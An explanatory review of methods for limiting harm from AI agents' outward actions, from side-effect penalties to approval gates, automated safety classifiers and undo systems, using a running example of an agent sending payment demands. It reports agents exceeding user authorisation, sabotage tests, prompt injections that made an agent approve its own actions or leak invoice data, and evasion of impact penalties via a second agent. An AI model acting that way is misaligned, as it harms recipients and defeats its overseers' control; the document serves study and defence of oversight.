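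They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each with a concern such as honesty or preventing harm. The default was whichever action involved the fewest violations. In one game, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting, the averages were:

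| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |

The rewards varied a lot between runs, so the first two rows are effectively tied. Moderate caution did not reduce the reward in this game, but the strictest target eliminated most of the agent's gain over always playing safe. The method also kept failures near the target in a coding test where a stronger agent sometimes had instructions to sabotage its work, though it solved far fewer tasks than an agent with no penalty.

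This is much closer than a gridworld to a working agent, and the overseers can read a letter and consider how a customer might take it. But the method learns from harm that has already happened. Overman and Bayati say that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average. It also needs feedback about each failure. Their guarantee holds despite a bounded delay in the feedback and random errors that cancel out, but customers who leave without complaining always push the measured failure rate down. If only half of the angry customers complain, an agent with a 10% target could settle at a true rate of 20%, and it would become less cautious each time a customer left silently.

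### Why strangers are harder than vases

An agent with an inaction baseline has to know what people would have done if it had not acted. The early experiments mostly used a simulator to work this out. The accounts agent would need to know whether the customer was going to pay on Friday anyway. If so, the letter affected only the customer's mood, and if not, it brought in £500. The ledger would show the same payment in both cases. A record of similar customers who got no letter would help the agent estimate the letter's average effect, but not what this customer would have done.

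Small actions also have effects that spread. Naiff and Goel point out that even lifting a finger can eventually alter the weather and, through it, which people are born. Lindner and colleagues explain that if ordinary actions change the future a great deal, a penalty on side effects makes the agent do nothing unless the penalty's weight is low, and then it no longer prevents real damage. The problem is worse for a more capable agent because it can foresee more of the consequences.

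A side-effect penalty could count only predictable effects. Lindner and colleagues discuss doing this by comparing the probability of each outcome with and without the action, averaged over everything else that might happen, but in 2021 they knew of no working implementation. The penalty could also use a coarse description of the world, so that a shop's agent forecasts how much customers will buy in total and ignores individual shoppers. This removes a lot of noise, but it could also hide the harm a wrongful demand does to a single customer.

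The most basic difficulty is that outward actions are usually supposed to influence people. A final demand is meant to change the customer's behaviour, so a penalty on that change would favour a letter the customer ignores over one that leads to prompt payment. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem at a chemical plant whose agent is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The agent may choose a process that makes a small amount of poison over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. Overman and Bayati's formula has a mild version of this problem, since it gives the same penalty to an action the overseers like much better than the default as to one they like much less.

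Finally, relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself can still do. The customer's legal bill doesn't restrict the accounts agent, so it adds nothing to the agent's penalty. Naiff and Goel describe work showing that an agent penalised for gaining abilities can get around this kind of measure by building a second agent and letting that one gain them.

### Counting other people's interests

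A direct repair is to reward the agent for how well off it leaves everyone else. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this when the agent finishes its task and the world is in its final state s_end. The last reward becomes

α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s_end),

where r is the agent's own reward, γ discounts the future, and each V is one possibility for how well others can do from that state, with probability P(V). The weights α₁ and α₂, which they call caring coefficients, set how much the agent values its own reward and everyone else's.

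They tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents each need the same key to enter a workshop. Each step subtracts one point, and α₁ is 1.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A selfish agent leaves with the key. Returning it would lose the agent one point and save the other agent 90, so it returns the key if it weights the other agent's points at more than 1/90 of its own. If the weight is above 1, it lets the other agent go first, which helps that agent but doesn't improve the total. In this case, a very small concern for others prevented nearly all the harm. But more concern isn't always better. In another example, an agent that cares ten times as much about a garden's owner as about itself builds a fence around the garden,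 which forces a third agent to take a longer path.

Alamdari and colleagues also consider other ways of combining people's interests. The agent could look only at the worst possibility, or it could lose reward for leaving others worse off than at the start and gain nothing for helping them. In one example, several agents want to play with the same doll. An agent that uses the average leaves the doll near most of the others, and one that uses the worst case leaves it nearer to the agent furthest away. One that only avoids harm leaves it where it was, because moving it would make someone worse off.

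A debt-collection agent that gave the customer's money the same weight as the creditor's would see no gain in collecting any debt, because paying a £500 invoice only moves £500 from one to the other. To avoid this, the developer would have to measure the customer's losses from a starting point where the customer has already paid what they owe, but in a disputed case the agent doesn't know how much that is.

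Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to get realistic estimates of what others value, and that one person's gains may be hard to compare with another's. Language models could supply rough estimates, but they are much better at predicting typical reactions than individual ones. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines side effects by their effect on other agents' agency, which may be easier to assess than those agents' happiness. For example, a developer may not know how upset a bad credit report would make a customer, but can often tell that it would stop the customer from borrowing.

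### Effects on what people know

Many outward actions do damage by changing what someone believes. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith call such changes epistemic side effects in their 2023 paper *Epistemic Side Effects*. A household robot that reorganises the kitchen cupboards may leave people unable to find the plates, even if it breaks nothing. An impact measure that tracks only physical objects would miss this, just as one that tracks only the ledger would miss a stranger opening a misaddressed demand.

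Klassen and colleagues extended an existing reinforcement-learning method so that it avoids some of these effects in certain cases, but they say the general problem is unsolved. A penalty on every change of belief would discourage any informative letter. A penalty on false beliefs is better, and it would discourage telling a customer who has paid that they still owe money. But the agent can apply this penalty only if it knows the truth and can predict what the reader will infer. The penalty also would not protect the customer whose demand went to the wrong address, because the stranger who opened it may have learned something true. Protecting that customer would require a rule about who may know what.

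### Learning what can't be reversed

All these methods need some idea of which changes are permanent. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, propose learning this from the order in which things happen. Vases go from whole to broken and almost never back. They train a function h that rises, on average, as time passes, while a further term keeps its values from growing without limit. If a step is equally likely in both directions, h stays the same. If it goes only one way, h rises. The agent's reward then becomes

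r − β × max{h(s_new) − h(s), 0}.

In their account, breaking a hundred vases raises h about a hundred times as much as breaking one, so this penalty also reflects the amount of damage.

The function h depends on whose behaviour it is trained on. In recordings of a craftsman who repairs pottery, broken vases become whole, so h would rank the two states in the wrong order. Rahaman and colleagues therefore use an agent that acts at random, which is unlikely to repair anything. In a complicated world, however, random actions leave much unexplored. A step that leaves h unchanged may also be irreversible, since two states can have the same value without any route between them.

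An agent should not send customers random letters to find out which reactions are permanent. The accounts agent could learn from the firm's old correspondence instead. In those records, "sent" always comes before "paid" or "customer lost", so the agent would learn that sending cannot be undone. But h would rise whether the customer paid or left, so the penalty would still not reliably favour payment.

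Recognising the one-way step is still useful. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask for feedback when the impact score is high, instead of having its reward reduced. In the five-state example, the agent could then draft and shelve letters freely and would stop to ask only before sending one. The score wouldn't have to distinguish good reactions from bad ones, because the owner would make that judgement.

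## Does asking a human for approval work?

An approval gate holds an agent's action until a person, or a model standing in for one, allows it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems in April 2026. Of these, 15 asked users to approve actions as they came up, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let users write rules for the agent.

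The case for asking the owner about the final demand assumed that the owner reads every question and knows the answer. Real approvers are much less attentive and well informed, to a degree that depends largely on how often the agent asks and what it shows them.

### How a gate chooses what to hold

The simplest approval gates use a fixed list of action types. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a three-level list in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser. The user has to confirm actions with real-world consequences and has to watch while the agent works on sensitive sites such as email. The agent refuses some high-risk tasks. A fixed list is predictable, but whoever writes it has to decide about whole types of action in advance, so the same rule for "send an email" applies to a thank-you note and a final demand.

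Users can also write the rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a design in which the user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for everyday consequences such as spending money or deleting something. A language model infers each tool's possible consequences from its description. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered. Sending the model's least confident cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

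A third option is to let a model judge each action. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and writes code, combines this with labels set by the developer, who marks every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Uploading a file is always irreversible, scrolling never is, and clicking a button may be. The system holds the "always" actions for approval, lets the "never" actions through, and has a language model judge the "maybe" actions using the history of the task.

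Under its instructions, that model should require approval for any action that could threaten someone's safety, be hard to undo, compromise data or privacy, or significantly affect "other users or external entities". It should also require approval when unsure. The user must therefore approve emails, purchases and submitted forms, but not an ordinary web search. Unlike relative reachability, this rule takes some account of outsiders.

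Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, and none worked with its normal settings, though this was partly because the agent's software was isolated. When they switched the safeguards off, text planted on a web page could get the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, so requiring approval is useful only if the agent can't grant it.

### What users want to approve

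People want gates on outward actions in particular. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. In one of them, the agent wrote to a professor and sent the email without showing it to the student first. After each task, the students rated their trust in the agent and their wish for it to ask before acting, on scales from 1 to 5:

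| Task | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check coursework before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. At the end, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews as a safeguard. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review.

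Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that users accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their permission. But quality may explain some of the regret, because the email also got the lowest success rating (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks). The coursework check had higher stakes, but the agent only named a file, which the student could look at before submitting anything. The email was the only outward action in the study, so we can't tell whether the students minded that it was irreversible or that another person saw it.

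The 12 people who tried Magentic-UI made a similar distinction. Several wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted a third answer besides yes and no. That would suit the final demand letter, since an owner who dislikes it may want to soften it rather than stop it.

### Approval fatigue

People who want to be asked for approval may not read the requests they get. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention of people who have to approve many actions. The largest test of it is in Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of automated checks as the default in Claude Code. Users had been approving 97% of requests for permission to act, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

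Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. Nor does the 39% measure vigilance, since people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt.

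The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed about the same. Fatigue may explain the decline, but so may differences between testers, since those who clicked through every prompt may have reached 50 sooner.

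Anthropic was testing its own product, which it sells partly on the promise of fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had little to lose from a mistake. The approval prompts showed coding commands, which are harder to read than a letter. An owner who knows the customers might well catch bad letters more often than the testers caught bad commands.

However, evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so differences in the work they were doing may explain some of the gap.

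Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the approval requirement. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompting. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

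An agent's explanations help little if users don't read them. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip the reasoning that agents display because reading it takes too much time or attention. One said that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

An agent that asks more often can therefore be less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, because questions about routine actions use up the attention that dangerous ones need. Suppose the accounts agent has 100 final demands to send, ten of which would drive the customer away, and it can pick out 20 unusual accounts that include eight of those ten. Suppose also that the owner catches 17% of bad letters when the agent asks rarely and 5% when it asks all the time. Asking about the 20 saves 1.4 customers on average, while asking about all 100 saves half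 a customer. At £20 a question, asking about the 20 leaves the firm about £5,000 better off than sending every letter without asking, and asking about all 100 leaves it no better off.

### Approving what nobody requested

Asking for approval can also fail when people read the question and say yes. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third group first wrote four standing rules, then decided on whatever those rules left open.

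The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, the second 53.9%, and the third only 39.6%. Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they decided little in advance. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A model better at spotting such actions could not have improved that result, because this one had missed none.

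Some participants may have wanted the travel insurance even though they hadn't requested it, and nobody was spending real money. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended, and the difference between that group and the second was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The study is still a warning to developers who expect users to set firm limits, because a rule that requires the agent to ask only postpones the decision until the user is busy with something else.

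### A classifier in place of the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version of the classifier that now replaces most of the approval prompts. The agent may always read files without the classifier's approval, and it may also edit files inside the project because the user can review those changes later. The classifier judges everything else, including commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

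The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from arguing its way past the check, and leaving out the results gives an attacker much less opportunity to influence the classifier through text hidden in a web page or file. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went too far.

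The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage would block the action, the second considers the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and turn to a person.

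Anthropic measured the false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work. It measured the misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised, usually out of eagerness to finish the task:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 89% from August doesn't show that the classifier has improved, because that test used planted commands that were clearly dangerous.

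In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared version's history. It also sometimes treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

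The accounts agent could easily run into the same problem. An owner who says "sort out the overdue invoices" may mean friendly reminders rather than a final demand that threatens legal action. A classifier could label the demand as serious and still treat it as something the owner had asked for.

The classifier's missing information matters more for letters than for commands. An order to delete a company's database is alarming whatever the circumstances. But a final demand for payment reads the same whether or not the customer has paid, and the payment would appear only in a result from the bank or the ledger. Anthropic has since given the classifier some similar facts for code, such as whether an upload is going to a public or private destination. For invoices, the software could check the bank account and any record of disputes just before sending, and give the classifier the results. This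 would catch many wrongful demands, but not justified ones that offend the customer.

Wang and colleagues argue that models can't replace human approval, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it, and because no model can work out a preference the user never expressed. They add that none of the 21 systems they surveyed relied on a model alone. That last point is much weaker now that Anthropic has made its classifier the default, although auto mode still falls back on a person. The argument about unexpressed preferences is still good, but asking helps only if the person pays attention to the question. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

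### The final demand with an inattentive owner

The testers' results can be put into the running example, purely as an illustration, since they come from coding commands. Suppose the owner allows every good letter and stops a share c of the bad ones. With a 10% chance that the customer would leave, asking is worth

0.9 × £500 − 0.1 × (1 − c) × £4,000 − £20 = £30 + £400c.

| Policy | Worth to the firm |
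|---|---|
| Send without asking | £50 |
| Ask an owner who catches 5% | £50 |
| Ask an owner who catches 13.6% | £84 |
| Ask an owner who catches 17% | £98 |
| Use a free check that catches 89% and blocks no good letters | £406 |
| Ask an owner who catches everything | £430 |

Asking for approval is still slightly worthwhile if the owner is as inattentive as the average tester, but not if the owner has already answered 50 questions, because the losses it prevents are then worth no more than the time it takes.

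Asking a tired owner to review what a good automatic check has already passed would achieve very little. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. At that rate, a second look at each letter would prevent about £2 of expected losses and cost £20.

The right balance between false alarms and misses also depends on the stakes. With the March error rates, the full classifier would be worth about £380 here. Its stricter first stage alone would be worth about £385, even though it blocks one good letter in twelve. The gap is trivial, but it suggests that settings chosen to keep programmers working may be too lenient for letters to customers, because a lost customer in this example costs eight times as much as a paid invoice brings in.

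### Asking better questions

Bad approvals are partly due to what approval requests leave out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the agent is allowed to send files, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains more than the totals.

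Researchers tested four ways of presenting approval requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the approver sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
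| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version, called a ledger, repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows exactly what the agent is about to do. It then describes the combined effect in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. It links each statement to the events behind it and leaves the approver to judge whether the combined effect breaks the restriction.

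Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and it is uncertain whether organising them helped further. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the ledger or the log.

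These approvers were probably more alert than an owner would be. There were only 12 requests, and half were unsafe, a far larger share than in ordinary work. Even with the short description, people refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. The better versions also took about twice as long to read as the short description, and an owner with 100 letters to approve might not keep spending that much time on each.

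The tracking system behind the ledger can also block actions by itself. Hossain and colleagues had it stop any action that broke the user's restriction or that it couldn't fully trace. Unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. But the system depends on complete records, and when some were missing, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%. A firm could use such a system to enforce an instruction not to chase disputed invoices, provided customers' complaints reach a record the system can read.

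Asking earlier may work even better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four kinds of oversight with 48 participants on the live web. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on plans. Those strategies helped people less with correcting such actions once they were visible, so most of the benefit apparently came from preventing them.

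This is consistent with Claude Code's users rejecting 39% of plans. A plan is short, lets the owner decide on many actions at once, and is easy to change because nothing has happened yet. For example, the owner could approve a plan to send reminders after 30 days and final demands after 90, except to customers who have queried the bill. The agent would then need to ask only about exceptions.

However, Mozannar and colleagues often found that their agents did more in a step than the plan described. Agents would still need an approval check before sending letters that the plan didn't cover.

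Some users now oversee agents by watching for trouble instead of approving each action. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. This can work for a coding job that lasts an hour, but not for a letter, because the agent sends it in a single step and the owner can't stop it afterwards.

### What an approver can't supply

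Even an attentive owner may know no more about the customer than the agent does. Suppose the owner has dealt with the customer only through a few invoices and has never spoken to anyone there. The owner would see the same odds as the agent and approve the letter, because sending it is worth £50 on average. But asking costs £20 and produces no information, so the owner's firm gains £30 on average instead of the £50 it would have gained by letting the agent send the letter without asking.

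People can also be confidently wrong about strangers. AI Village's team hadn't expected such a negative reaction to the thank-you note to Rob Pike, so they might well have approved sending it. An approver can catch a wrong amount or address, but can't tell how someone feels about messages from machines without knowing that person a little.

People asked for approval may also judge an action mainly by what it could do to them. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the user hadn't requested a call. Only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. The call takes up a stranger's time, while the post exposes the user. This pattern is consistent with approvers putting their own interests first, but it is weak evidence that they are indifferent to strangers, because a call about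 a flight is a small imposition and possibly a useful one.

Magentic-UI's gate has this limitation too. It can hold an action because of the effect on outsiders, but the decision then goes to the user, who may not care. With a clearer prompt, an indifferent owner would understand the harm better and still approve the letter. Some principals, like the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, don't want to be asked at all.

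Protecting the recipient therefore requires some rules that the owner's approval can't override. Claude Code's auto mode already has rules like this. Its classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Those rules protect the user's own side, but a developer could write similar ones to protect third parties. For example, the accounts agent could refuse to send a final demand while a customer's query about the bill is unanswered. The owner could still send the letter by hand.

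## Can outward actions be delayed, tested small or undone?

A firm can reduce the harm from its agent's mistakes, so that less depends on anyone judging a message correctly. It can delay a message, limit how many people it reaches, or try to repair the damage afterwards.

### Holding a message back

The simplest measure is to let the agent write drafts but not send them. The blogger miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, proposes a software layer to do this for every outside service. It would save emails as drafts, mark calendar events as tentative and hold chat messages in a queue until someone reviews the batch. Each message to someone outside the organisation would need explicit approval. Miclchen roughly estimates that reviewing 20 routine actions takes two to five minutes, but a reviewer working that fast could easily miss a bad message.

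Drafts can also confuse the agent. If it believes a reminder went out on Monday when the reminder is still in the queue, it may send a follow-up to a message the customer never got. The software can mark the reminder as pending, but then the agent has to plan for someone rejecting it.

Delayed sending doesn't need a reviewer. Gmail gives users 30 seconds to cancel an email, according to miclchen. That is enough for a person who notices the wrong name just after clicking, but an agent has no reason to look again unless new information arrives. An overnight hold would give the bank time to report new payments. Suppose these reports let the agent catch a quarter of the final demands that would drive a customer away. If each demand has a 10% chance of losing a customer, at a loss of £4,000, the hold saves an average of £100 per demand.

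An agent can also hold its messages until the rest of the task has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Their software makes the bookings at once because it can cancel them, but it keeps the email back until every booking has gone through. They tested several methods on 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because an earlier step had failed:

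| Method | Wrong emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate for earlier steps afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a saved checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email misclassified | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two older methods also let no wrong emails through, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the protection depends on the developer's labels, so a developer who followed Zhai and colleagues in treating email as compensable could lose it. Atomix also relies on other software to judge whether a message is right. On its own, it would release a final demand for an invoice that had already been paid, as long as no step had failed.

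*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole task before anything leaves the system. In the paper's example, an agent reads server logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step looks reasonable, but together they can leak the key. In the researchers' test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks before any harmful effect went out, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built those comparison methods themselves, so the result supports checking whole tasks more strongly than it supports Cordon's lead over real products.

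### Tying approval to the exact letter

If there is a delay between approval and sending, the letter may change in between. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose that an approval should cover only the version the approver saw. Their software stores the decision with a hash, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters a single character. A separate program, not the agent, holds the credential for sending. Before it sends anything, it checks that:

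- the task passed through the required approval step
- the approval was made under the policy that governs this task
- the letter's hash matches the approved one
- any reused or automatic approval is valid.

If the agent changed £480 to £500 after the owner's approval, the letter would not go out.

The researchers tested the approval-step check on 999 artificial plans, and it accepted the sound ones and rejected the faulty ones. They also replayed 271,035 records of people reviewing code changes, translations and writing suggestions. The hashes matched in all 252,386 cases where the reviewed item was available. These results show the record-keeping works, but no live agent tried to get around it. Many coding agents could, because they run with access to the user's credentials.

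The replay also showed the danger of skipping reviews. One rule automatically let through supposedly low-risk translations, but the human reviewer had decided differently in about 63% of the reviews it skipped. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say a valid approval can still be wrong. If the customer pays after the owner approves the letter, the hash still matches, which is another reason to check the bank account just before sending.

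### Limiting what the agent can do

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for running agents' actions, proposed "damage confinement" for actions that nobody can undo. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk of a misdelivered pizza but deny the agent access to a bank account. GoEX gave each task only the credentials it seemed to need, so a request to send a Slack message unlocked only Slack. It chose the credentials by looking for the service's name in the request, but that name doesn't identify the people the user wanted to contact. A firm could further restrict the accounts agent to addresses already in the ledger.

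Limits on the number of actions and on spending also cap the total loss. If the agent can send at most five final demands a day, a faulty batch can lose the firm no more than five customers, worth £20,000, before someone can check the results the next morning. A spending limit should cover the whole day too, because an agent that can't pay more than £200 at a time can still make a hundred payments. Neither limit makes any single letter safer, and a spending cap doesn't limit how much a customer can lose from the firm's mistakes.

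### Sending to a few people first

Suppose the agent has to send 500 customers a notice about new payment details. There is a 10% chance that the notice is faulty, and each faulty copy costs £10. Sending it to everyone at once has an expected loss of

0.1 × 500 × £10 = £500.

The agent could instead send the notice to ten customers and wait. If it is faulty, there is an 80% chance that the fault shows and the agent stops. The first ten copies cost £100 in either case, and the other 490 cost £4,900 if the fault stays hidden. The expected loss is now

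0.1 × (£100 + 0.2 × £4,900) = £108,

before the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than the £392 it saves.

Most of the £108 comes from faults that the first ten customers don't reveal, so a larger first batch may be better. If customers report faults independently, an 80% chance with ten people implies about a 15% chance for each person. The result then depends on the size of the first batch:

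| First batch | Chance that a fault shows | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | £226 |
| 10 | 80% | £108 |
| 27 | 99% | £33 |
| 100 | almost 100% | £100 |

The best size here is about 27. Beyond that, the extra faulty copies cost more than the extra information saves.

All of this depends on the agent waiting long enough. If customers take two weeks to notice a wrong account number and the agent waits a day, the chance of detection might be only 10%, and the expected loss rises to £451. Silence is then also weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. It lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to only about 9%, compared with about 2% when the chance of detection is 80%.

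The first recipients also have to resemble the rest. An agent that starts with the firm's friendliest customers, or its own staff, will miss a fault that affects only customers who pay in euros. Choosing at random is better, but if the fault affects 2% of customers, a random sample of ten has only an 18% chance of including any of them. The agent should therefore include a few customers from each group that the notice might treat differently. Those customers bear a risk for everyone else, which is a reason to try the notice on staff first.

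Recipients may talk to one another. If one of the first ten posts an insulting notice online, the other 490 can read it there, and stopping the mailing no longer contains the damage. Later customers may also react differently because of what they have heard, so the first reactions become a poor guide to theirs.

Finally, a single copy may do all the harm. If there is a 10% chance that the notice accidentally includes the whole customer list, and the first leak costs £5,000, the expected loss is £500 whether the agent sends ten copies or 500. Sending in stages also does little for a final demand to a single customer. The firm can try the template on a few debtors to find a wrong account number, but their reactions won't show whether this customer will leave.

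### Compensating for earlier steps

The saga, with its paired steps, comes from databases, where long jobs held on to data and made shorter jobs wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed letting other work run between a long job's steps and using compensating transactions to amend a job that failed partway. The drawback is that other people can act on a step before the job is complete. If an agent books a hotel room and cancels it an hour later, the hotel may already have turned someone else away.

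*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Its software logs every tool call. When a step fails for good, the software looks for an alternative, and if there is none, it compensates for the earlier steps in reverse order. For instance, it cancels a flight using the confirmation number from the booking. On complex problems, it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and computing use than methods in which a language model plans the recovery. But if the software finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. The researchers call this a simplification. It is dangerous for outward actions, since a tool may have no compensating action because its effects are permanent.

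GoEX could have a language model write the undo for an action. It recorded whether the undo worked, so that the model would be wrong at most once about each type of action. For files and databases, it could first try the undo on a copy. Patil and colleagues hoped this would let people check results afterwards instead of approving every step, but they reported no benchmark results. They counted deleting a Slack message as an undo, although someone may have already read it, and accepted that a sent email can't really be reversed.

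*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which repairs faults in cloud computing systems, has been tested more thoroughly. It scores the severity of a fault as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service agreements and lost capacity. The agent tries a repair of up to 20 commands. If the score gets worse, the software undoes the repair and the agent can try something else. Otherwise, the repair stays. STRATUS rejects any action that can't be undone or replaces it with a reversible one, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

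STRATUS, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 repair problems from the benchmark AIOpsLab when it could undo failed attempts and retry, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt per problem. The next-best agent solved six. Undoing failed attempts made a large difference, though the test was small. STRATUS also solved nine of 18 problems from a second benchmark, but in eight problems there it exploited artificial faults that disappeared after a restart, which real faults may not do.

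The guarantee that STRATUS leaves a system no worse assumes that undo works perfectly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. It also doesn't cover what customers experience during a repair. One example plan shuts down every copy of a service, installs an update and starts three copies again. If the software then undid the update, anyone who had needed the service in between would still have gone without it. The researchers acknowledge that interactions with the outside world are hard to undo. Under a rule against actions that can't be undone, the accounts agent could reconcile the ledger and rewrite drafts as often as it liked, but it could never send the final demand.

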